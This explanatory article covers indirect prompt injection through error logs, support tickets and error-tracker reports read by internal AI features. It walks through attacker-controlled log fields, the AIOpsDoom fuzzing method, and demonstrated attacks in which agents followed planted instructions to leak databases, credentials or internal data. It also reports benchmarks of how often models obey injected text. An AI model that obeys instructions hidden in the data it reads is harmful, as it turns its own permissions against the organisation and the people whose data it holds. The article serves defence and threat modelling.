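# Indirect prompt injection through error logs and other untrusted data read by internal AI features

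## Logs, language models and indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that continues text and can follow instructions in ordinary language. The attacker places an instruction in data, such as a web page, an email or a log file, that the model later reads while processing a request from someone else. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker has changed what the software does without having access to it.

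Companies now use language models to read their own error logs, alerts and support tickets. An internal AI feature is a function of this kind that only an organisation's own staff or systems can start. Much of what it reads is untrusted data, which someone outside the organisation can write or influence. For example, anyone who can load a company's website can usually add a line to its logs.

### What a log contains

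Telemetry is the data that running systems record about themselves. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues divide it into logs, metrics and traces in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a security study of language models in IT operations. Logs are text records of single events, such as an error or a change of status. Metrics are numbers tracked over time, such as processor load or requests per second. A trace follows one request through all the services that handled it, which helps engineers find where it got stuck.

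An error report is a more detailed record that an application sends when its code fails. It typically holds the error message, the chain of function calls that led to the failure and some details of the request. An error tracker, such as Sentry, collects these reports and groups repeats, so that a thousand crashes with the same cause appear as one issue. Customers write support tickets themselves. These tickets are not telemetry, but the same AI features often read them.

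Here is an invented log entry from a web shop:

```
time=2026-10-05T14:02:11Z  level=error  service=catalogue  status=404
msg="unknown product id"  path="/product/2421"
referer="https://shop.example/spring-sale"
user_agent="Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0)"
```

The shop's server produced the time, the level, the service name, the status code and the message. The other three fields came from the visitor. `path` is the address the visitor asked for, `referer` is the page they supposedly came from, and `user_agent` is the browser they supposedly use. The web's protocol does not verify the last two, so the visitor's software can put other text there. The visitor also triggered the entry by asking for a product that the shop does not have. An engineer would see strange text in the referer as merely strange, but a language model may respond to it differently.

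### What the features do

The simplest internal AI features read data and display text, and a person decides what to do about it. For example, an engineer clicks a button next to an error and gets a paragraph on the likely cause, or a model labels each incoming alert as urgent or routine.

Other features use an agent, a language model that works in a loop and can call tools such as a log search or a command line. In IT operations, an alert can start an agent that searches the telemetry for a cause and then recommends or carries out a repair.

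A developer can connect a coding agent to an error tracker and ask it to fix the newest errors. The connection often uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The agent fetches the error reports, reads the source code and proposes changes. Many coding agents can also run commands on the developer's machine, with the developer's own permissions.

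### How a prompt comes together

All of these features must pass their material to a language model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software has turned into numbers.

Suppose an engineer asks for a summary of the web shop's errors over the past hour. The application starts the prompt with the developer's instructions, usually called the system prompt, which describe the task and the rules for the answer, and then adds the engineer's request. Next it adds the matching log entries, which it fetches itself or the model retrieves by calling a search tool. It separates the parts with role markers, special tokens that label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. The model receives everything as one list of tokens and computes a likely next token, then another, until it has written an answer or a tool call. The application adds any tool output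 to the end of the same list. LevelBlue's *When User Input Lines Are Blurred*, a security consultant's account from late 2024, compares this combined input to “one big prompt party”.

The log entry's referer field is now in the same sequence as the developer's rules. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a standard model uses the same table of embeddings for the whole sequence. The word “delete” therefore gets the same embedding in the system prompt as in the referer field. Later steps mix in information from neighbouring tokens, including role markers, which provides clues about where a word came from. It is unclear whether these clues can ever be enough.

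Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that they cannot be enough for a guarantee. Their argument considers the best possible guesser, who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must say whether its source is trusted. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, the guesser's error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text are. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the guesser still errs once in a hundred cases.

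The formula is standard statistics, so the result depends on whether the overlap is real. The first-step embeddings clearly overlap, but the three independent researchers assume that the later representations, on which the model's decisions depend, do too. Even if they are right, their preprint rules out only perfect prevention inside the model and does not establish how rare failures could become. The result also does not apply to systems in which something outside the model decides which actions to allow.

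### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instruction (the payload) into the model, for instance to get a customer-service chatbot to ignore its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the payload is in data that the model reads for someone else.

The term "indirect prompt injection" dates from early 2023, when most discussion of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that applications had begun to feed retrieved documents to their models, and that this “blurs the line between data and instructions”. They tried attacks on Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on test applications of their own. When the chat in the browser's sidebar read an open web page, text on that page could steer it, even if the user couldn't see the text.

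Greshake and colleagues also distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker plants text and hopes a search retrieves it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends text to a system that will process it anyway. Their example of active delivery was an email that reaches an automated spam detector. Log entries resemble the email because an outsider makes a request, and the company's systems store the request's text and later pass it to the model.

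### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack that security engineers already knew. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. If a carelessly written website pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, the visitor can change the command by typing a fragment of SQL.

The standard defence against SQL injection is the parameterised query. The program gives the database a command containing a placeholder and passes the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value, so the text cannot alter the command's structure. If the visitor enters valid SQL in the name field, the database looks for a customer whose name is that exact text. The method does not depend on detecting suspicious text.

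In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that a language model does not separate commands from values as a database engine does, because for the model “there is only ever ‘next token’”. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. Two years earlier the NCSC had suggested that prompt injection might become the “SQL injection of the future”, as Malwarebytes noted in *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it can lead web developers to expect an equivalent fix. He prefers to call the model a confusable deputy, after the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who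 lacks them.

His argument concerns models as companies build them today. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture meant to separate instructions from data.

### Teaching a model to rank its sources

Model developers train their models to respect the role markers, usually with an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), ranks system above developer, developer above user and user above tool. The set of acceptable responses initially includes every possible response, and each role's instructions narrow it, starting with the highest-ranked role. The model should ignore any instruction that would leave the set empty.

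If the developer tells the model to answer in English and a log line contains an instruction to answer in French, the model can't do both, so it follows the developer. But an instruction in a log line to add one sentence to the end of the summary conflicts with nothing, so on a literal reading of the rule the model should follow it. The formula is presumably a simplification, but it shows that ranking instructions differs from denying them authority. A feature that reads logs needs the stricter principle adopted in *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), under which tool output may inform the answer but may not introduce new instructions.

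OpenAI trains a model by rewarding it for keeping a higher-ranked rule when a hostile lower-ranked message tries to make it break that rule. An attacker model writes the message and revises it against the model in training, and a small program checks whether the reply kept the rule. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and raised its average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on a fixed internal set of prompt injections against agents rose from 44% to 100%.

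People were harder to stop. The same study paid 127 remote workers to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. They succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, despite making more attempts per task against the retrained model (about 52 on average, compared with 33). The tasks included protecting a PIN and avoiding a banned word, so the percentages do not apply to log summaries. But the results show that persistent attackers can still break a model that does very well on fixed tests.

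The choice of training examples may be part of the problem. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into its goal and the constraints on it. They find that the existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contain no cases in which two goals conflict. Adding such cases improved two smaller open models on tasks they had not been trained on. A payload that tries to replace "summarise these errors" with another task looks very much like a conflict between two goals.

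### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure the problem without an attack. For instance, they asked a model to judge the sentiment of a passage that also contained a request to say what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appeared in the answer, the model had carried out the request instead of analysing it. Among the cases where a model answers such a question when it is placed in the instructions, the separation score is the share where the model does not answer it when it is placed in the data.

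Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, with GPT-4 at 20.8%. The test treated the user's message as data, which is slightly unfair to models trained to answer users. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the test. Retraining raised the average score of the seven open models to 95.5%, but the share of legitimate requests they carried out fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are now historical.

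In July 2026, McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer reported tests of 32 model configurations. The tests covered conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and conflicts between the user and text returned by a tool, such as emails, web pages and support tickets. On average, the models followed the higher-ranked instruction in 84.6% of the system-user conflicts and 69.6% of the user-tool conflicts. They passed 98.3% of the checks when the tool text contained no injection, so an inability to do the basic task does not explain the failures.

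Scores on tool conflicts varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 100% and Qwen 3 235B-A22B at 5.4%. Resistance also depended on the kind of instruction. Models refused to close other people's support tickets in 94.0% of cases, but resisted an instruction to misreport what the tool had returned in only 45.4%. Adding a detailed warning about injections to the system prompt raised the average on tool conflicts from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20's score rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen's barely changed. The tests used prepared texts in four styles of delivery, and no attacker revised them, so Claude Opus 4.6's 100% applies only to those texts.

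In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for a reason in the models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the marker from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the marker's effect. The researchers then labelled real users' messages as tool output. In four open models, the probes still put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88%, because the style of the text outweighed the effect of the marker.

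The same measurement predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the command stayed the same and only its framing varied. The attack worked 2% of the time when the command registered most weakly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models which resist injections have mostly memorised what attacks look like, and do not reliably perceive who is speaking. That may be too strong. Their probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Claude Opus 4.6's score does not show whether it perceives the source or recognises the attack. The two explanations predict different results when a payload resembles nothing in the training data, which may well be true of text disguised as an ordinary error message.

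## Why limiting a feature to staff does not protect it

Suppose the web shop from the example log entry has a staff dashboard. Each morning an employee logs in and clicks a button, and a language model reads the previous day's errors, summarizes them and opens tickets for the developers about any faults it finds. The shop's checkout page, which anyone can visit, has a field for coupon codes.

One evening a visitor types a long sentence into that field. The shop's software expects a short code and throws an exception, an error that interrupts the program. The error handler logs the exception together with the visitor's sentence. The next morning's click passes that sentence to the model. The visitor has no account on the dashboard and may not know it exists.

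### Three questions about access

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can already do and what they want. For an internal AI feature, it can start from three questions:

- Who can write the data that the feature reads?
- Who can start the feature?
- With whose permissions does it run?

Requiring a login means only employees can start the feature, but it doesn't limit who writes the data the feature reads or what the feature may do. At the shop, anyone with a web browser can write that data, because failed coupon codes end up in the log. The feature runs with the permissions of the dashboard's own account, which can read every error the shop records and create tickets. In other products, the feature uses the permissions of the employee who clicked.

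A manager could still make a reasonable case that the login is enough:

1. Only employees can start the feature, and it has no public interface.
2. The company knows its employees, and none of them wants to attack it.
3. Someone who cannot start the feature cannot give it instructions.
4. Therefore, nobody hostile can give it instructions.

The manager could add that a hostile employee would not need the AI feature, because they could misuse their own access directly. This is a good argument about direct prompt injection. A login keeps out anonymous attackers and attaches a name to every request. It also stops an outsider from trying a payload and using the answer to improve it, as the paid attackers in OpenAI's study did.

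The argument fails at premise 3, which people rarely state, perhaps because it holds for so much ordinary software. A program that counts failed coupons does the same thing whatever text the coupons contain, but a language model may act on that text. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an attack may be possible without any direct input from the user. If the shop ran its summary on a schedule, no employee would need to click anything to start it.

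### What the attacker needs

The visitor needs only a form whose errors the shop logs, not a password or a stolen account. They have to guess that a model will read the log, and they probably don't know which model it is, what its system prompt contains, which tools it can call or when someone will start it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, notes that an attacker also cannot control whether an agent ever reads the planted text. If the shop bought the feature from a vendor, the visitor may be able to buy the same product and practise on it.

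Attackers may have different goals. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests four of them: hiding activity, raising false alarms, extracting information and taking over the model's output. At the shop, someone testing stolen payment cards might want the summary to leave out the resulting errors. Someone else might want a ticket that sends a developer to a hostile website.

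An attacker can submit the form in seconds and use a script to submit it many times. The attacker risks drawing attention, but public forms receive a lot of junk, and a failed payload may look like more of it.

### The confused deputy

The visitor doesn't have permission to open tickets in the shop's system, but the dashboard does, and the visitor's text may cause it to open one. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, which is much older than language models.

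In the standard example, a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the system's billing file because it records usage there. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. Because the compiler has permission, it overwrites the billing records.

At the shop, too, every access check passes. The employee is allowed to start the summary, and the dashboard's account is allowed to read the log and create tickets. None of these checks tests whose instruction led to the ticket. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security company Ox Security made the same point about agents in general: “The agent already has the permissions it needs.”

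The compiler can avoid the problem by opening the output file with the user's permissions instead of its own, because it can keep track of which file name came from the user. But a language model computes a tool call from the whole prompt, so the application has no reliable record of whose words caused the call. This is why Karanjai and colleagues consider the confused deputy problem inherent in log analysis by language models.

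Running the feature with the employee's permissions instead of a powerful shared account stops employees from using it to exceed their own rights, but the visitor can still exploit whatever rights the employee has. Least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs, reduces the possible damage but doesn't stop the feature from mistaking the visitor's text for instructions.

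### Why internal features can be worse placed than public ones

A shop's public chatbot usually needs only the current customer's orders, while the error summary needs everyone's errors, which may contain names, addresses or access tokens. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, notes that the impact of an injection grows with the affected system's privileges and the sensitivity of its data. Companies often give internal tools broad access because only staff can use them.

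Staff may also trust the output more, because a ticket from the company's own dashboard looks like routine work and a developer has little reason to suspect that a customer influenced it. The employee who requested the summary may never have seen the original log entry, since the feature is meant to save them from reading it.

The delay between the visitor submitting the text and the model reading it makes an attack harder to investigate. If the visitor submits the text in the evening and the model reads it the next day, during an employee's session, the audit record may show only that the employee requested a summary and the dashboard opened a ticket.

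The delay also hinders the attacker, who usually can't see whether a payload worked. A public chatbot, by contrast, answers immediately and lets an anonymous person try repeatedly. Whether an internal feature is at greater risk than a public chatbot therefore depends on what the feature can access and whether any of its output reaches the attacker.

### The comparison with stored cross-site scripting

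Stored cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack web developers already know, has the same structure. An attacker submits text containing a script, and the website saves it. When someone later views the page that displays this text, their browser runs the script.

One version of the attack targets log viewers. The attacker puts the script in a field that the site logs, such as the browser name in the example log entry. If an administrator later opens the log in a web-based viewer that inserts the text into its page unchanged, the script runs in the administrator's browser and can use the administrator's session. Requiring a login for the viewer doesn't prevent this, and it means that whoever triggers the script probably has valuable permissions.

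*Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), from the database company Supabase, uses the term "Stored Prompt Injection". Dataconomy (2025) reported that an attack on Salesforce was the AI-era equivalent of cross-site scripting (XSS).

A log viewer can prevent script injection by escaping the text, which means replacing the characters that begin a script with codes that the browser displays but does not execute. Escaping does not prevent prompt injection, because the payload can consist entirely of ordinary words. Prompt injection is also less reliable, since a model may follow an injected instruction on one occasion and ignore it on another, while a vulnerable browser will normally run an injected script every time.

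### The odds of one attempt and of a hundred

An attempt can fail at several points, so its chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(logged) × P(retrieved | logged) × P(followed | retrieved) × P(effective | followed)

The vertical bar means "given that". At the shop, the attack succeeds only if the software logs the coupon text, the feature includes that entry in the prompt, the model follows the instruction, and the result achieves what the visitor wanted, such as a ticket that a developer believes. With invented values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 for these steps, the chance of success is 2.25%.

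The visitor can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0225)ⁿ. This chance passes 50% at the 31st attempt and reaches about 90% at the 100th.

Measurements of the third factor, whether the model follows the instruction, vary widely. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested injections collected from real websites on 13 models that summarised web pages. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that read the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. By contrast, Karanjai and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 83.4% for three production models that analysed logs without added defences.

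The payloads probably explain much of this gap. Nearly all of the website injections simply told the model to drop its task, while Karanjai and colleagues wrote theirs to test log analysis. Hostile entries also made up a fifth of their 12,847-entry benchmark, far more than one would expect in an ordinary shop's log. If the third factor is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds falls from 90% to about 20%. If it is 0.834, a single attempt has a 19% chance. The formula can show where a defence would help, but a company needs measurements from its own system to work out its actual risk.

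Real attempts are not independent either. A payload that fails on a model today will probably fail on the same model tomorrow. In an extreme case, one payload in ten always works on the shop's model and the other nine never do. The third factor still averages 0.1, but a visitor who sends one payload 100 times now has only about a 10% chance of success, because repeating a payload that never works doesn't help. Sending 100 different payloads would bring the chance back towards 90%, if they differed enough to succeed or fail independently.

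Timing matters too. If the visitor submits all 100 payloads in one evening, the model may read them all for a single summary, so it runs once instead of 100 times. An engineer may also notice a hundred strange coupon codes, and could block the sender or clear the entries before anyone starts the summary.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, argues that 99% is a failing grade in security because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. This is true of attackers who can search for a weakness. Someone who submits coupon codes to a shop without seeing any result can't search very well, unless they have a copy of the commercial product the shop uses. They can then test payloads in private and send the shop only the one that worked.

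An error tracker can lower the chance of success. Trackers often group errors by where in the code they occurred, so 100 coupon exceptions may become one issue, from which the feature reads a single example. The shop will almost certainly log at least one of the 100 attempts, but the other three factors now apply only once, to that example. The chance of success falls from 90% to 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5%.

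Grouping can also help the attacker. An issue with 100 events ranks higher in a list of the most frequent errors, and if that guarantees it is retrieved, the chance doubles to 5%. An attacker who can trigger errors in different parts of the site can create separate issues. If nobody resolves the coupon issue, it may appear in the summary every morning, giving one stored payload many chances to work.

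### Demonstrations with tickets and web forms

In 2025, security researchers demonstrated such attacks using support tickets and sales forms. Tickets and forms reach staff more directly than error logs do, but the answers to the three access questions are much the same.

In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) of the security vendor Cato Networks attacked Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product. Posing as an outside customer, they submitted a ticket containing a prompt injection payload. A support engineer then processed the ticket with an AI tool connected through Atlassian's MCP server. The tool followed the payload with the engineer's permissions, collected internal data and wrote it into the ticket, where the customer could read it despite never having access to the MCP server.

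The attack therefore used the ticket both to deliver the payload and to return the data. The shop's coupon field cannot return data, so an attacker there would need another way to receive it. Through an ordinary web search, Waizel and colleagues also found that many companies have public service portals attackers could target. They do not report how often the attack worked, and Cato sells controls for this kind of AI use.

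They also describe a longer attack that they did not demonstrate. An intruder takes over a business partner's email account and submits a feature request containing a hidden instruction. When a product manager uses an AI template to reply, the tool posts a comment with a phishing link on every open Jira issue, under the manager's name. A tester clicks the link the next day and downloads malware.

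The firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack using Supabase, whose databases many applications use to store customer data. In the demonstration, a developer asks the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest support tickets. Willison (2025) explains in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the agent connects with a special role that bypasses row-level security, the database rules that limit which records each user can see. One ticket contains a payload that instructs the agent to read private data and write it into the ticket's message thread, which the customer can open.

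According to Pomerium, a vendor of access-control software, the customer in this case could create only their own tickets and messages. The human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to the sensitive tables, so a worker who fell for the same text could not have leaked the data. Only the developer's agent had full access. It processed the same tickets and leaked the data without violating any database permission.

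Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to potentially malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The shop's dashboard has the first two. Whether it has the third depends on who can read its tickets and what the tickets can contain.

*When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack by Zenity Labs that comes closest to the coupon example. Many companies automatically turn support emails into Jira tickets. Zenity sent an email with an encoded payload presented as the value of an exception. A developer would expect a bug report to contain an unreadable value, so the text would not look out of place. The decoded payload contained instructions for Cursor's agent to find a credential, referred to by a harmless made-up name, in the company's code and include it in a request to an outside website.

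ForcedLeak involved a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's widely sold platform for AI agents. Noma Security reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and rated its severity at 9.4 out of 10. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affected organisations that used Agentforce with the Web-to-Lead feature enabled. Web-to-Lead places a form on a company's website and saves each sales enquiry in the company's customer database. An attacker could write malicious instructions in the form's description field, and the agent would follow them when an employee later worked with the enquiry.

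The attacker still needed a way to get the data out. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains that Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses included an expired domain, which an attacker could acquire. Data sent there would appear to go to an approved destination. Salesforce told Salesforce Ben, a news site about its products, that it had released patches to stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. In the probability chain, this change lowers the chance that the attack is effective, but not the chance that the model follows the instruction.

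### Evidence of criminal use

Researchers staged all four of these attacks. By late 2026 there was ample evidence that outsiders plant hostile instructions for AI systems, but few reports of confirmed damage. In August, Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP, a software security non-profit, had again ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications.

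Large searches of the web find many injections, but most are not criminal attacks on other people's systems. In a sample of 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 hosts. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, often to keep AI crawlers away from their content or to identify them. Another 17.6% were in material such as job postings, and only 1.8% came from comments and similar user contributions. The comments are most like the coupon field, because in both cases an outsider writes into someone else's system.

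Google also searched public web pages for injections. A small number were meant to make an AI system send out data, including one with instructions to email a password file and the contents of a folder for login keys. However, in a passage in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google's researchers say they did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as those using the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. They concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

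Some web injections are plainly fraudulent. Unit 42 found a scam advertisement containing hidden instructions for an AI reviewer to approve it, but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

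Attackers also target the AI tools that employees and security analysts use. A Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099 put an injection in a malicious script to disrupt AI-assisted analysis of the script, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). The injected text concerned nuclear weapons, presumably so that the model would refuse to continue. Such analysis tools are usually open only to staff, but they must read files written by attackers.

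In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing email that contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for their AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might present it as urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

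Another company, Forever Security, says it found a hostile instruction file for coding agents in a customer's downloads folder. The file resembled engineering notes and contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the company stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage and later reproduced it with two widely used coding agents, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code.

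Criminals can also buy tools for this purpose. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed forums for software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Prices start at about $150 a month. None of the four advertised products targets logs or error reports. Proofpoint considers the methods experimental and says that most reporting on indirect injection still comes from research and speculation.

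Such prompts can also come from legitimate companies. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse. In December 2026, the company said it would stop.

Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well. Google's account of intrusions in late 2026 fits this explanation. Attackers had begun letting AI agents carry out whole stages of an intrusion, but *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the mechanics, such as stolen credentials and unpatched systems, “remain the same”.

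None of these criminal cases involved a company's error log, but that is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful one could be hard to recognise. At the shop, investigators would find a failed coupon code from one evening and a ticket that the dashboard opened the next morning at an employee's request, and they would have to work out that the coupon code had caused the ticket.

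## How outside text enters a log and reaches the model

Outsiders can put text into a company's logs in other ways besides the coupon field in the web shop. These routes differ in how much text they carry and how likely staff are to look at the resulting entries. The logging system may then shorten the text, re-encode it or group it with other entries, and the AI feature may not select it for the prompt.

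### Fields that an outsider fills in

A web server usually logs every request, including the successful ones. The visitor's software supplies the address, the `referer` and the `user_agent`. Some systems also log the request body, which holds the contents of a submitted form.

Servers also log failed logins, including the attempted username, so that staff can see which accounts someone is trying to get into. An outsider without an account can therefore put text in the log by typing it into the username field.

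Outside text can also enter a log through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as shop.example into network addresses. Anyone can ask the shop's name server for an invented name ending in shop.example, and a server that logs its queries will record that name. A DNS name can have up to 63 characters between two dots and about 250 in total, whereas a User-Agent can be much longer because HTTP sets no maximum.

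In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) treat user agents, web addresses, request bodies, DNS queries and attempted usernames as attacker-controlled fields in security logs. They point out that the attack traffic itself delivers the injected text. Security systems log SQL injection probes by design, so an intruder can add a message for the model to the same request.

Tom Neaves, a security consultant, tried several of these routes for LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*. He put payloads in the User-Agent, the requested address, the username of a remote login, and the account and domain names of a Windows login. In each case, a model followed the payload when it summarised the resulting log entry. These were single demonstrations, so they show that the routes can work but not how often.

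The Windows test also showed that a documented length limit may not protect a log. The documentation gave a maximum of 20 characters for a username, which leaves little room for an instruction. Neaves submitted 30 characters, then 120, and found all of them in the record of the failed login. The domain field behaved the same way, so one failed login could carry at least 240 characters, or about 40 English words. Neaves reports in *Scenario 3*, a follow-up post for LevelBlue, that Microsoft did not think the issue needed immediate servicing.

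### Errors that quote their input

An outsider often can't tell which parts of a successful request a company logs. Input that causes an error is more likely to be logged, because developers want to see it so that they can reproduce the failure. In an interview for CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Dario Pasquini said that a request for a page that doesn't exist will very likely end up in the log, along with other details such as the User-Agent.

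Pasquini and colleagues give two examples from a test application, a small social network. When they requested a page that didn't exist, the web server's error entry included their text in both the page's path and the referer. When they asked to follow a user who didn't exist, the application logged a warning that quoted the supposed username in full. The outsider's words then appear in the middle of a sentence that the company's own software wrote, and the log may not mark where they begin and end.

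### Error trackers with public keys

An outsider may not have to cause an error to get text into an error tracker. A company that uses Sentry adds Sentry's software to its application, and the software sends a report when the code fails. It gets the destination from the Data Source Name (DSN), a line of text that combines Sentry's server address, a project number and a public key.

The DSN can stay in the server's settings when a program runs on the company's own server, but not when code runs in a visitor's browser. The browser needs the DSN to send a report, and the visitor can inspect everything the browser receives.

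Sentry designed the DSN to be public. Its documentation page *Data Source Name (DSN)* explains that the key is safe to publish because its holder can only submit new events and related data. The help centre article *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* likewise says that the holder cannot read, modify or delete anything in the account.

This write-only design protects the data Sentry already holds, but it doesn't verify who sent a report or whether the error happened. Sentry acknowledges in its documentation that anyone can abuse a DSN to send events “with any information they want”, though it says this is rare. A customer can block the sender's network address or replace the key. On a website, replacing the key helps only briefly, because the new one also has to appear in the public code. For software installed on customers' devices, Sentry recommends a way to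 change the DSN without a new download, since revoking the old key would otherwise cut off reports from every copy still using it.

The design makes sense if a person reads the reports, because a false one mostly wastes that person's time. The risk is greater if a coding agent reads them and tries to fix the errors. Someone with the DSN can also invent the whole report, including the error message and the function calls that supposedly led to it, whereas the company's server writes some of the fields in an ordinary log entry.

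### How AIOpsDoom places its text

AIOpsDoom is an automated attack that Pasquini and colleagues built to test agents in IT operations. It is designed for an attacker who has no account and doesn't know anything about the agent, its model, or which inputs the company records. The attack requires only that the company have a public interface and that at least one kind of telemetry include something sent through that interface.

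The tool first scans for services reachable from outside, and a crawler records the requests a browser makes as someone uses the site. It discards images and other static files and keeps the addresses that accept input, such as a login form, a search box or a shopping cart. The scan can also reveal which server software the company runs, which helps the attacker write a believable payload.

AIOpsDoom then uses fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which a program sends many malformed inputs to see what breaks. For each address it has found, AIOpsDoom puts the payload into one field at a time, including form values, cookies and headers, but leaves login tokens and similar fields unchanged. It also requests pages that don't exist, sometimes with the payload in the address itself, in case the server logs only that part of the request.

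The agent still has to look at the telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues found three ways in which such agents start:

- An alert starts the agent, for instance after an unusual number of errors.
- A person files a ticket or asks for help in a chat.
- The agent runs on a schedule and looks for faults.

The failed requests that carry the attacker's text into the log can also trigger the alert that prompts the agent to read it. In the experiments, the alert fired after more than 100 "not found" or server errors within 60 seconds. Ordinary intruders try to avoid attracting attention this way. If the agent runs on a schedule, the attacker can leave errors in the log and wait for the next run. If it responds to tickets and outsiders can file them, the attacker can report a fault and choose both when the agent runs and what the ticket says.

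For every 100 requests, the tool left an average of about 75 records containing its text in the social network's telemetry, 22 in a hotel-booking application's and 5.5 in an online shop's. One request can create several records, so fewer than three-quarters of the requests to the social network may have got through. The attack can still work with few records, because one can be enough if the agent reads it. The full attack succeeded in 90% of trials across the three applications.

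### Why protecting the log's format does not help

Security engineers have long known that outsiders can abuse logs. In a classic log injection, the attacker puts a line break into a field and follows it with text in the log's format. A reader then sees two entries, and the second, forged one might record a login that never happened. Other versions use control characters to cut an entry short or disrupt the program that reads it.

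The usual defence is to encode line breaks and control characters, or to store each entry in a strict format such as JSON, where quotation marks and escape codes keep values separate. If the web shop does both, the visitor can no longer forge an entry, and a program that reads the `referer` gets exactly the text the visitor sent.

That text still goes into the prompt, and encoding it does not stop a payload written in ordinary words, just as escaping it in a log viewer would not. Pasquini and colleagues therefore consider strict log formatting and the usual input cleaning ineffective against their attack, which never needs to break the format.

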